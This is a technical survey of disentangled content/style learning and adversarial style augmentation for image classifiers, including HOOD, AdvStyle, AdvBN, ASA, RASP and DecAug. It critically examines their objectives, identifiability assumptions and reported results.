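### The causal model and its labels

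HOOD assumes that two hidden causes produce each image X. Content C determines the class label Y, style S determines a domain label D, and the two together determine the pixels. Huang and colleagues also assume that C and S are independent, so the joint probability is

$$P(X,Y,D,C,S)=P(C)\,P(S)\,P(Y|C)\,P(D|S)\,P(X|C,S)$$

The content encoder g_c and the style encoder g_s estimate C and S from the image. A class classifier f_c predicts Y from the content features, a style classifier f_s predicts D from the style features, and a decoder rebuilds the image from both.

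Class labels come with the dataset. For unlabelled images, HOOD uses the model's own prediction as the label if its confidence is at least 95%. Domain labels need no human annotation. Huang and colleagues pick four image transformations at random from RandAugment, a standard pool of operations, and label each image with the transformation it has undergone. Unaltered images get a fifth label. (They tried between two and six transformations. With too few, the model saw too little variety, and with too many, the style classifier's task became too hard.)

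In many causal models, the domain determines the style, as when the time of day determines a photograph's brightness. HOOD reverses this because the program first changes the style and then records the label.

This source of labels also restricts what counts as style. If the program applies the transformations without regard to class, the domain label is independent of the class by construction, but natural scenery is not. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the class and so helps to predict it. No domain label would record the background as style, so a content encoder trained this way could well include it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that existing transformations cannot cover every style found in the real world.

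### The variational bound

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each image and its two labels under the causal model. That requires an integral over all possible contents and styles, which is intractable. Variational inference replaces it with a lower bound that the encoders can estimate by sampling. HOOD maximises

$$\begin{aligned} &-\mathrm{KL}(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(C))-\mathrm{KL}(q(s|x)\,\|\,p(S))\\ &+\mathbb{E}_{c}[\log q(y|c)-\log q(d|c)]+\mathbb{E}_{s}[\log q(d|s)-\log q(y|s)]\\ &+\mathbb{E}_{c,s}[\log p(x|c,s)] \end{aligned}$$

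The two KL terms keep the encodings close to standard Gaussian distributions. The terms log q(y|c) and log q(d|s) reward correctly predicting the class from content and the domain from style, and the last term rewards accurate reconstruction.

The other two terms concern cross-prediction. q(d|c) is the probability that the style classifier gives to the true domain when it receives content features, and q(y|s) is the probability that the class classifier gives to the true class when it receives style features. The bound subtracts the logarithms of both, so maximising it pushes both probabilities down. The paper's text says that maximising the two log-likelihoods separates content from style. That must be a slip, because maximising them would reward content features that reveal the domain.

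With five domains, a uniform guess assigns the true domain a probability of 20%. The term −log q(d|c) contributes 0.11 when the style classifier assigns the true domain 90%, 1.61 at 20% and 4.61 at 1%, so the reward keeps growing as the probability falls below chance. A classifier can reliably rule out the true domain only if the content features still contain information about it, so pushing cross-prediction below chance does not remove domain information from those features. A training target of 20% for every domain would avoid this incentive.

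The subtractions come from dividing the joint probability by q(d|c) and q(y|s). Both are at most one, so the division can only raise the total, and the result is no longer a proper probability distribution. HOOD's objective can therefore exceed the log-likelihood, so it is not a valid variational lower bound, though it can still serve as a training loss.

### The two searches

After 100,000 training iterations, HOOD holds the weights fixed and searches for two perturbations e of each image. To make a style-shifted sample, the program minimises

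$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\mathcal{L}_d\big(g_c(x),g_c(x+e)\big)-\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_s(g_s(x+e)),d\big)$$

and to make a content-shifted sample, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}=\mathcal{L}_d\big(g_s(x),g_s(x+e)\big)-\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_c(g_c(x+e)),y\big)$$

Here L_d measures the distance between two sets of features and L_ce is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

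| | Style-shifted sample | Content-shifted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept close | Content | Style |
| Loss raised | Style classifier's, on the domain d | Class classifier's, on the class y |
| Training target | Original class y | Unknown |

The style search succeeds once the style classifier can no longer identify the transformation. Any pattern that makes this five-way classifier fail is enough, so the search need not produce a plausible new style.

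HOOD's content search raises the same loss as ADA's search, but ADA trains the model on the resulting image with its original label, while HOOD trains the model to reject it. If the perturbation is too small for a person to notice, the two methods give opposite targets to images that look the same.

For domain adaptation, where the developer already has unlabelled images from the target conditions, Huang and colleagues change the style objective to

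$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{style}}=\mathcal{L}_d\big(g_c(x),g_c(x+e)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_s(g_s(x+e)),d'\big)$$

where d′ is a separate domain label for the target images. The sign of the second term is now positive, so the search moves the image towards the target style instead of away from its own. A computer-generated car, for example, should come to resemble a photograph while keeping the label "car".

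The searches limit the perturbation to ε = 0.03, but Huang and colleagues do not specify which norm they use to measure its size. An image from CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and 0.03 is the limit for each value, each can change by up to about 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. If 0.03 is instead the limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by at most about 0.0005, far less than one level.

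In the paper's pictures of augmented images, content-shifted objects become unrecognisable, while style-shifted ones keep their shapes and change colour or texture. The CIFAR10 pictures exaggerate the change, however. Huang and colleagues made them with a magnitude of 4.7. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this can only be a Euclidean length, and it corresponds to an average change of about 22 brightness levels. A perturbation of at most 0.03 per value has a Euclidean length of at most 1.66, so the exaggeration is at least 2.8-fold. If 0.03 is itself a Euclidean length, it is 157-fold.

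These factors apply if 0.03 limits the whole perturbation, as in the general formula. The formula for individual steps instead applies the limit to each step, so the 15 steps of a search could add up to 0.45 per value. On any of these readings, the pictures do not show the images the model trained on.

The program stores the finished samples in two datasets. HOOD uses the style-shifted samples for ordinary supervised training. It uses the content-shifted samples to train a one-vs-all classifier, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, to treat each sample as unknown and distinct from its original class. At test time only the content branch is active, and the system rejects an image if its OOD score is 0.5 or more.

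The published algorithm runs the search at a single point in training. The learning-rate schedule spans 500,000 iterations, and if training lasts that long, the samples stay the same for the last 400,000 while the weights continue to change. ADA instead searches again in every round.

### When the content encoder leaks

Suppose that an image has one true content value x₁ and one true style value x₂, and that the content encoder is slightly wrong and outputs

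$$c = x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$$

The bird is a waterbird if x₁ is above zero. An image starts at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, so c = 0.5. The style search raises x₂ by 1 while holding c fixed, so x₁ must fall by 0.2, to 0.3. When x₂ reaches 2.5, the true content, x₁, is zero, which is the class boundary. When x₂ reaches 4, x₁ is −0.3, and the image shows a landbird but is still labelled "waterbird". The distance term in the objective is zero throughout, so the search does not penalise the error.

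Two predictions follow from this example. Larger style shifts are more likely to make the label wrong, so the samples that would otherwise be most useful for learning about new conditions are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Images near a class boundary become mislabelled after smaller shifts. One that starts at x₁ = 0.1 crosses the boundary when x₂ has moved by only 0.5.

Such a leak is hard to see in ordinary images. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow standard Gaussian distributions, c explains only 3.8% of the variance in x₂. Using c to guess whether x₂ is positive would give the right answer 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. The encoder would show almost no leak on the training set, but a search that moved the style far beyond its usual range would still make labels wrong.

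A linear mixture is also a credible model of real encoders. In *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, Ngweta et al. treat the features of pre-trained vision models as linear combinations of content and style and derive a way to undo the mixing. They report that the corrected features improve accuracy under style shifts.

The two-number example leaves out deep networks' sensitivity to tiny perturbations of the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues studied. HOOD's content search may find one that moves the content features far from their original values without changing the object. The model is then trained to reject an intact duck.

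### Whether content and style can be separated at all

Style and content cannot be separated without labels or other assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any set of two or more independent hidden factors, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor with every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. A model with the mixed factors generates the same images as one with the true factors, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is right.

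HOOD's own prior gives a simple example. Let c and s be independent standard Gaussian variables, and define

$$c'=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad s'=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent standard Gaussian variables, although each is half content and half style. The KL terms in the bound compare the encodings with that prior, so they do not help identify the true pair.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Good models were also hard to pick, because computing the separation scores requires the true factors. When they chose settings that scored well on one randomly drawn dataset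 and metric and applied them to another, those settings matched or beat randomly chosen ones 54.9% of the time.

HOOD uses class and domain labels, so the theorem does not rule out its separation of style and content. In the rotated pair above, each variable would help to predict both the class and the domain, and the bound would penalise that. But the separation depends entirely on the labels, so HOOD does not separate out a feature that varies without any domain label.

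Labels are not the only way to obtain a separation. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from pairs of images, an original x and an augmented version x̃. They define content as whatever is the same in both and style as whatever may change. An encoder g minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2 - H(g(x))$$

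The first term penalises the encoder for keeping anything that differs between the two images. The entropy H rewards spread-out outputs, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same output and encourages it to keep everything the two images share. At the optimum, the output equals h(c) for some invertible function h, so it contains all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content implies.

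The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible function turns the hidden factors into the image and that the number of content dimensions is known. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and its changes must cover a whole neighbourhood of values. The result holds only at the global optimum with unlimited data. The theorem recovers only content, and unlike HOOD's causal model, it allows content to influence style.

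von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, such as hares and teapots, with known position, rotation and colours. They trained encoders on different augmentations and measured how well a linear classifier could recover the object's class from the features.

| Change between the paired images | Accuracy on object class |
|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% |
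| Large crops | 28% |
| Rotation | 33% |
| Colour distortion | 42% |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 59% |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% |

None of these augmentations is meant to change the class, so by the theorem every encoder should have preserved the class information. When small crops were the only augmentation, the background colour could be predicted perfectly from the features, but the class no better than chance. When von Kügelgen and colleagues instead changed the hidden factors directly and re-rendered the scene, class accuracy was 100% whichever factors they varied. They attribute the failures to image-level operations that break the theorem's assumptions, for example by adding colour variation absent from the original images.

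HOOD trains on class labels, so it's unlikely to lose the class altogether, but the small-crop result still matters because a background that no augmentation alters meets the definition of content, and the encoder keeps it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content or style, a particular concern in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. They also found that an encoder with more output dimensions than there are content factors uses the extra ones for style, and nobody knows the right number of dimensions for natural photographs.

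Huang and colleagues follow this work in using augmentations to define style, but they do not prove a comparable theorem for HOOD. HOOD's loss also differs, relying on domain labels and failed cross-prediction instead of matching the content features of paired images.

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) removes the need for pairs. It proves that both content and style are identifiable from several domains, up to invertible functions, under two main assumptions. First, the block of content variables must be independent of the block of style variables. Second, the domains must vary enough that any set of hidden values that constrains the style has a different probability in at least two of them. Waterbirds violates the first assumption because bird type and background are correlated.

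A mathematically correct separation of content and style may still be wrong for the task. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) defines content as the information that all domains share and style as whatever is specific to a domain. If one domain is photographs of men and the other is photographs of women, facial expression is content and the features that distinguish the sexes are style. This division suits a classifier of expressions, but for a classifier of sex it puts the class itself under style, so a style-shifted sample that kept its original label would be mislabelled.

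### The cross-prediction check

Huang and colleagues checked whether HOOD separates content from style on CIFAR10 by passing both kinds of features through both trained classifiers. The class classifier gave meaningful predictions only for content features, and the style classifier only for style features. They conclude that the separation works.

The check shows that training achieved what the bound rewards. It is much weaker evidence about what information remains in the features, because the bound trained these same classifiers to fail on the wrong input. The style classifier may fail on content features simply because they encode the domain differently from style features. A stronger test would train a new classifier to predict the domain from the content features. Even that test would cover only the chosen transformations and could not detect a lake encoded in the content features.

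Cross-prediction can also succeed when content and style are properly separated, if the two are correlated. In simulations with known factors, the content representation learned by von Kügelgen and colleagues always explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It also explained 7% of the variance in style when all factors were independent and every style factor changed in each pair, but 80% when content influenced style. Because bird type and background are correlated in Waterbirds, an encoder that captures only the bird should still predict the background fairly well. If backgrounds had domain labels, HOOD's penalty on cross-prediction would push that encoder to discard information about the bird.

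*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, reports that separation metrics do not always agree and that their estimates differ systematically.

In the detection experiment, Huang and colleagues also report average OOD scores of 0.16 for style-shifted data and 0.83 for content-shifted data, which are on the correct sides of the 0.5 threshold. The reported standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.6, but scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.83 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.46, even over only three runs. The deviations may be in different units, but as printed they do not show how much the two groups overlap.

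### Detection, semi-supervised learning and adaptation

All the results below come from Huang and colleagues' own experiments, with three runs per setting. They trained a separate model for each application, so the detection scores and the accuracies under shift come from different models.

In the detection experiments, the known classes came from SVHN house numbers or from CIFAR10, with 100 labelled images per class and 20,000 unlabelled ones. (The paper lists 20,000 unlabelled images per class, but CIFAR10 has only 6,000 images per class.) The strongest competitor was OpenGAN, which trains a discriminator on generated images that closely resemble the known data. The table gives AUROC.

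| Unknown images | SVHN, OpenGAN | SVHN, HOOD | CIFAR10, OpenGAN | CIFAR10, HOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 83.8% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 80.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.5% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Flowers | 79.3% | 80.9% | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Caltech (objects) | 86.7% | 85.3% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Dogs | 86.8% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 90.9% |

HOOD came first in ten of the twelve comparisons, and OpenGAN did better on the other two, Caltech with SVHN and Flowers with CIFAR10. HOOD's average lead was 0.75 points. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gives p-values below 0.05 for four of HOOD's ten wins and for neither of its losses. HOOD led the simplest baseline, the probability of the top class, by around 30 points, but that baseline is easy to beat because it scored between 47% and 57%, close to random.

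The CUB and Dogs tests for CIFAR10 are flawed because they score a system on rejecting classes it already knows. CIFAR10 has bird and dog classes, so these images only show them in a new style, and a system that generalises well should accept them. HOOD's highest AUROC in the table, 90.9%, comes from the Dogs test.

The semi-supervised experiments mixed unknown classes into the unlabelled training data. For CIFAR10, labelled images came from the six animal classes and unlabelled ones from all ten. For CIFAR100, the labels covered the first 60 of the 100 classes. HOOD leaves out unlabelled images that it scores as unknown. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images and on corrupted versions. Each cell below gives accuracy with 50, 100 and 400 labels per class.

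| Test images | OpenMatch | T2T | HOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, clean | 84.1 / 85.3 / 87.9% | 82.7 / 83.6 / 86.0% | 83.6 / 84.2 / 86.2% |
| CIFAR10, corrupted | 41.4 / 42.9 / 45.8% | 41.4 / 45.6 / 49.9% | 44.4 / 48.4 / 50.7% |
| CIFAR100, clean | 65.8 / 68.5 / 72.9% | 65.2 / 67.6 / 72.0% | 66.4 / 68.0 / 73.3% |
| CIFAR100, corrupted | 36.0 / 36.5 / 38.6% | 41.0 / 39.6 / 41.4% | 40.8 / 41.7 / 43.7% |

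OpenMatch, which trains for consistent predictions across transformed copies of an image, beat HOOD on clean images in four of six settings, including all three with CIFAR10. But HOOD led OpenMatch by 3 to 5.5 points on corrupted images, which is the best evidence in the paper that HOOD copes with covariate shift. T2T, which filters the unlabelled data with an OOD detector, trailed HOOD by at most 3 points on corrupted images and was slightly ahead on CIFAR100 with 50 labels.

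In the adaptation experiments, the model was trained on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain with extra classes. It had to classify the known objects and reject the rest, and one accuracy figure covers both tasks. On Office, which has images of 31 kinds of object from three sources, HOOD beat the best competitor by 0.5 to 3.4 points in five of six transfers. In the sixth, from webcam to high-quality camera pictures, it scored 98.3% against the competitor's 99.5%. On VisDA, where the source images are computer-generated and the target images are real, HOOD reached 72.4%, which Huang and colleagues report as six points above the next method.

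The extra searches and encoders make HOOD slower. On one graphics card, it took 11.4 hours for detection, compared with 7.8 for OpenGAN, and 13.7 hours for semi-supervised learning, compared with 10.5 for OpenMatch.

### Removing one part at a time

Huang and colleagues removed each part of HOOD in turn and retrained to find out which parts matter. The detection column uses CIFAR10 with LSUN as the unknown data, and the semi-supervised column uses clean CIFAR10 with 400 labels per class. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. The number in brackets is the p-value from a Welch t-test against full HOOD, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the removal had no effect.

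| Part removed | Detection (AUROC) | Semi-supervised (accuracy) | VisDA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.12 ± 0.6 | 86.22 ± 2.7 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |
| Style-shifted samples | 85.95 ± 1.8 (0.9) | 83.32 ± 2.0 (0.2) | 66.3 ± 2.5 (0.03) |
| Content-shifted samples | 82.50 ± 2.2 (0.1) | 85.40 ± 0.8 (0.7) | 71.8 ± 1.2 (0.6) |
| Both kinds of sample | 80.83 ± 0.8 (0.001) | 81.14 ± 1.2 (0.07) | 65.4 ± 1.2 (0.005) |
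| Disentanglement loss | 84.94 ± 1.3 (0.3) | 82.55 ± 1.1 (0.1) | 64.6 ± 0.9 (0.005) |

On average, detection drops by 3.6 points without content-shifted samples and barely changes without style-shifted ones, which fits the theory. On VisDA the pattern reverses, and detection drops by 6.1 points without style-shifted samples and by 0.6 without content-shifted ones.

Three runs are too few to confirm all of this. The detection score without content-shifted samples varied so much between runs that only a drop of about 5 points would have brought the p-value below 0.05. The effect of style-shifted samples on VisDA has a p-value of 0.03, but this is modest evidence because the table contains twelve comparisons. The drops from removing both kinds of sample are clearer for detection and VisDA. In the semi-supervised column, full HOOD's scores varied so much that the effect of any removal can't be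 distinguished from chance.

Removing the disentanglement loss lowered accuracy on VisDA more than removing all the synthetic samples. The version without the loss, which still trained on both kinds of sample, scored 64.6%, while the version with the loss but no samples scored 65.4%. This difference is well within the variation between runs. The result is consistent with the leaking-encoder example, in which a search guided by badly separated features produces samples with wrong targets. However, the loss also shapes the classifier directly, so the comparison cannot show that bad samples caused the lower score.

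In the paper's appendix, Huang and colleagues report that adding content-shifted samples to semi-supervised training caused a sudden drop in accuracy compared with plain training. This conflicts with the ablation table, where the version with only content-shifted samples scored 83.32% and the version with neither kind scored 81.14%. The results would be compatible if the appendix experiment gave the samples their original class labels instead of the rejection target, but the description does not make this clear.

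The detection and adaptation columns of the ablation also both use settings that favour HOOD. The detection column uses CIFAR10 with LSUN, where HOOD's lead over OpenGAN was the second largest of the twelve comparisons, and the adaptation column uses VisDA, which Huang and colleagues single out for its large gain. The ablation also doesn't test random perturbations of the same size in place of the searched ones, so it supports using extra samples more than it supports the two adversarial objectives that produced them.

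## Perturbing style through feature statistics

HOOD learns from data what counts as style, and errors in its encoders can give a sample the wrong label. Other methods define style in advance as the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel and treat everything else as content, so a search for new styles changes only two numbers per channel.

### What a channel's mean and spread control

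A colour image has a red, a green and a blue channel. Each layer of a convolutional network turns its input into a feature map, a stack of channels that each record how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position. Suppose a channel has the values xᵢ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ normalises the channel, and new statistics μ′ and σ′ can then take the place of the old ones:

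$$x_i' = \sigma'\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'$$

A channel with the values 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so its normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Moving the mean to 5 and doubling the standard deviation gives 1, 5 and 9. The values keep their order and relative spacing. If they are brightness values, the picture is now lighter and has more contrast, but its shapes are in the same places.

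In *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, Kim and Han (2023) trace the idea to research on style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. AdaIN does this by replacing the mean and standard deviation of each channel in a photograph's feature map with those from, say, a painting's feature map. In the image itself, these statistics control brightness, contrast and colour cast. In a hidden feature map they can also affect texture, because lowering both for a channel that responds to stripes makes the stripes fade everywhere.

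An adversarial search over these statistics uses the gradients

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu'}=\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i'},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma'}=\sum_i \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i'}$$

The gradient for each feature statistic adds up the gradients over all positions, so contributions that point in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A search over these statistics cannot produce the fine, nearly invisible noise of an ordinary adversarial attack. It also cannot replace the lake behind a bird with a forest, because it changes the bird and the water together and leaves every wave in place.

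### One gradient step on the image

Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, search over the statistics of the image itself. Their method, AdvStyle, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the red, green and blue channels of each image, and normalise the image with them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the segmentation loss with respect to these six numbers.
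3. Add γ times the gradient to each number, with γ = 3.
4. Rebuild the image with the new numbers and keep the original label of every pixel.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of the losses on the original and the rebuilt image.

A training crop of 768 by 768 pixels has almost 1.8 million values, and the search changes them all by adjusting six numbers. The search has no distance penalty or projection, so only the step size and the size of the gradient limit the change. Zhong and colleagues found that one step worked about as well as several, whereas ADA took 50 steps per image on street scenes.

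They trained on GTAV, a set of street scenes from a computer game, and tested on three sets of real street photographs (CityScapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary). The average mIoU rose from 27.4 to 37.4 with ResNet-50, from 31.5 to 37.3 with the larger ResNet-101, and from 26.0 to 32.1 with the small MobileNetV2. With SYNTHIA as the source, ResNet-101 gained less, from 28.3 to 32.3. The figures are averages over three runs, without error bars.

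Zhong and colleagues also compared AdvStyle with their own version of ADA's pixel search. The table gives the average mIoU on the three real datasets for ResNet-50, with and without two ordinary augmentations (random colour changes and blur).

| Adversarial search | Without colour changes and blur | With both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Pixels | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Six statistics (AdvStyle) | 35.3 | 37.4 |

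AdvStyle's lead over the pixel search shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.4 when training already includes colour changes and blur, which vary some of the same properties that AdvStyle does. Changing the six numbers at random raises the score to 33.1, which achieves more than half of AdvStyle's gain over the baseline.

In another test, a model trained on GTAV scored about 73 on GTAV's own test images, but about 53 when Zhong and colleagues gave those images the statistics of CityScapes photographs. The ResNet-50 baseline scores 29 on real CityScapes photographs. If the networks are comparable, this suggests that colour and contrast, which the six numbers describe, account for a little less than half of the drop from 73 to 29. The rest must come from differences that AdvStyle cannot imitate, such as the shapes of cars or the layout of streets.

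AdvStyle worked best with γ between 1 and 10, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that a value as large as 40 may produce unrealistic styles. They compared these values on the real photographs, which a developer with only game images would not have.

In image classification, AdvStyle raised the average accuracy of models trained on MNIST from 49.3% to 66.0% on other digit datasets. Accuracy on USPS rose from 76.9% to 81.6%, whereas Volpi and colleagues had found that ADA lowered it. When models were trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.4%.

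### Multipliers for a whole batch

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, move the search inside the network. Their method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), starts from a ResNet-50 that already classifies the photographs of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They split the network after its second convolutional stage and leave the front part unchanged. For each batch of 256 images, AdvBN computes the mean μ of every channel over the whole batch and replaces the features f by

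$$f'=\delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu)+\delta_\mu\,\mu$$

Each channel has one multiplier δ_σ for the spread and one δ_μ for the mean, both with a neutral value of 1. In each of six search steps, every multiplier moves by 0.2 in the direction that raises the loss, and a projection keeps it within 1.1 of its neutral value. The back part of the network then trains for 20 epochs on the original and the perturbed features, both with the original labels. All images in the batch share the same multipliers, so the perturbation resembles the shared patterns of UAT and DAT more than ADA's separate search for each image.

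The bound is so loose that a multiplier can fall from 1 to −0.1 in six steps. At zero, a channel has the same value everywhere, so its pattern is lost. At −0.1, the values 2, 4 and 6 become 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8, so the differences between them shrink to a tenth of their size and change sign. The argument that changing the statistics preserves the pattern therefore fails at the low end of the range.

Shu and colleagues tested on four altered versions of the ImageNet task. ImageNet-C contains images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and its score is a weighted error rate, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy on photographs with Instagram filters, on black-and-white sketches and on photographs repainted in the style of paintings.

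| Training | ImageNet-C (error) | Filters | Sketches | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 67.2% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 73.7 | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5% | 27.9% | 11.9% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because that model also received extra training after the standard procedure. AdvBN beats it by 1.0 to 2.8 points. Even with AdvBN, the model misclassifies almost nine in ten repainted photographs. Combined with AugMix, a method that mixes several ordinary image transformations, AdvBN lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 68.4 to 64.6 but raised accuracy on sketches only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

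For street scenes, Shu and colleagues used a tighter bound of 0.5 and three steps. They trained on SYNTHIA's New York-like city in spring, one of the sources on which ADA had usually lowered the score. AdvBN raised the mIoU on highway scenes, averaged over five conditions, from 18.7 to 25.9. Adversarial training on pixels reached 23.5 with the same network, so here too, perturbing statistics instead of pixels explains only part of the gain. When the network was trained on the highway at dawn and tested on the city, AdvBN raised the average from 27.2 to 31.0.

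### Learning how much each statistic should vary

AdvStyle and AdvBN choose a specific shift. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, instead learn the size of a random one. Their method, ASA, draws new statistics for each image from

$$\mu'=\mu+\epsilon_\mu\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \sigma'=\sigma+\epsilon_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma$$

where ε_μ and ε_σ are standard Gaussian noise. The widths Σ_μ and Σ_σ have one value per channel and persist from batch to batch. An earlier method, DSU, sets them to the variation it finds in the current batch. ASA trains them to raise the loss. It passes them through a gradient reversal layer, which leaves values alone on the forward pass and multiplies gradients by −λ on the backward pass, with λ = 5. One ordinary training step then lowers the loss through the weights and raises it through the widths, so there is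 no inner loop. ASA also sets no explicit bound on the widths.

This changes what the search looks for. With a small width Σ on one channel's mean, the expected loss is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\mu+\epsilon\Sigma)]\approx \ell(\mu)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^2\,\ell''(\mu)$$

The noise raises the mean as often as it lowers it, so the effect of the loss's slope averages to zero. The widths of the noise grow where the loss curves upwards, since a large change in the statistic there raises the loss on average. AdvStyle instead follows the slope, changing each image's statistics in one direction.

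Zhang and colleagues placed ASA at six positions in a ResNet-50, from the first convolution to the fourth residual block. They trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three. The table lists results by training domain.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | 69.2% | 38.0% | 31.4% | 50.5% |
| DSU | 71.4% | 76.9% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 57.3% |
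| ASA | 77.3% | 78.8% | 50.3% | 61.8% | 67.1% |

Almost half of the average gain comes from the model trained on sketches, which nearly doubles its accuracy. Sketches have little colour or texture, so a model trained on them may simply never have met the statistics of a photograph. (The baseline here is more than eight points below the one that Zhong and colleagues report for the same kind of test, so only the gains within each paper are comparable.)

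Random noise alone does not explain the result, because DSU also adds noise. Accuracy was 61.6% when Zhang and colleagues learned only the overall size of the noise and took the proportions between channels from the batch, and 64.9% when they learned only the proportions. An alternating search without the reversal layer reached 68.1%, slightly better than the standard version.

### Stopping before the label becomes doubtful

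Kim and Han's method, RASP, moves the feature statistics towards a randomly chosen wrong class, because a search that only lowers the probability of the correct class may produce an unrealistic image. RASP can perturb the statistics before the second, third and fourth residual blocks, each time with a probability of one half. It takes up to five signed steps, scaled to the size of the original statistics, and stops as soon as the model gives the correct class a probability below 80%. A second component, NFM, mixes the normalised features of the perturbed image with those of the original, which pulls the content back towards the original while keeping the new style.

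Kim and Han trained on all but one domain of each dataset and tested on the remaining one. With a ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 38.3% to 42.6% on DomainNet, from 63.9% to 67.3% on OfficeHome and from 78.3% to 84.7% on PACS. Without NFM, the PACS average was still 83.7%. However, accuracy on real photographs fell from 57.9% to 56.8% on DomainNet and from 95.6% to 94.1% on PACS. As with ADA on USPS, searching for difficult styles lowers accuracy when the test images are easy.

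The stopping rule helped. Lowering the threshold from 80% to zero reduced average accuracy on OfficeHome from 67.3% to 65.7%, though clip art, the hardest test domain, improved slightly. The random target class mattered less. Moving away from the true class, rather than towards a random one, reduced accuracy on PACS by only 0.6 points, to 84.1%, and did slightly better on sketches.

However, the rule uses the model's own predictions to check whether the label is still right. If the model ignores the colour that separates two species of bird, its confidence will stay at 80% while the image changes from one species to the other. If the model relies on an irrelevant background colour, the rule stops the search early, when training on a larger change would help most.

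In the same comparison on PACS, AdvStyle reached 78.8%, half a point above ERM. Zhong and colleagues had found a gain of 6.5 points with a single training domain. Three training domains already differ widely in colour and contrast, so perturbing six image statistics adds less variety. RASP scored 81.4% when applied to the image channels and up to 83.0% when applied to a single hidden layer.

### A learned context branch

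*DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) splits a network's features z into a category branch z¹, which predicts the class, and a context branch z², which predicts a context label. It does not assume that style lies in the feature statistics. The context label is the domain on PACS and an attribute such as "on grass" or "in water" on NICO, so on NICO the context branch can learn about scenery that a shift in colour would not change.

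To keep the branches apart, DecAug penalises the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, g₁ for the class loss and g₂ for the context loss, both with respect to z:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\left(\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 1 if the gradients are parallel, 0.5 if they are 45 degrees apart and 0 if they are perpendicular. At zero, a small movement that raises the context loss fastest leaves the class loss unchanged. DecAug then takes one step in the context branch,

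$$\tilde z^2=z^2+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where g is the gradient of the context loss with respect to z², ε is the maximum length and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A final classifier receives z¹ and the perturbed z̃² together and has to predict the original class.

DecAug leaves the category features unchanged, so unlike HOOD it needs no penalty for moving them. But the guarantee from the perpendicular gradients holds only for very small movements in z, and these gradients do not keep class information out of z² when class and context are correlated, as in Waterbirds.

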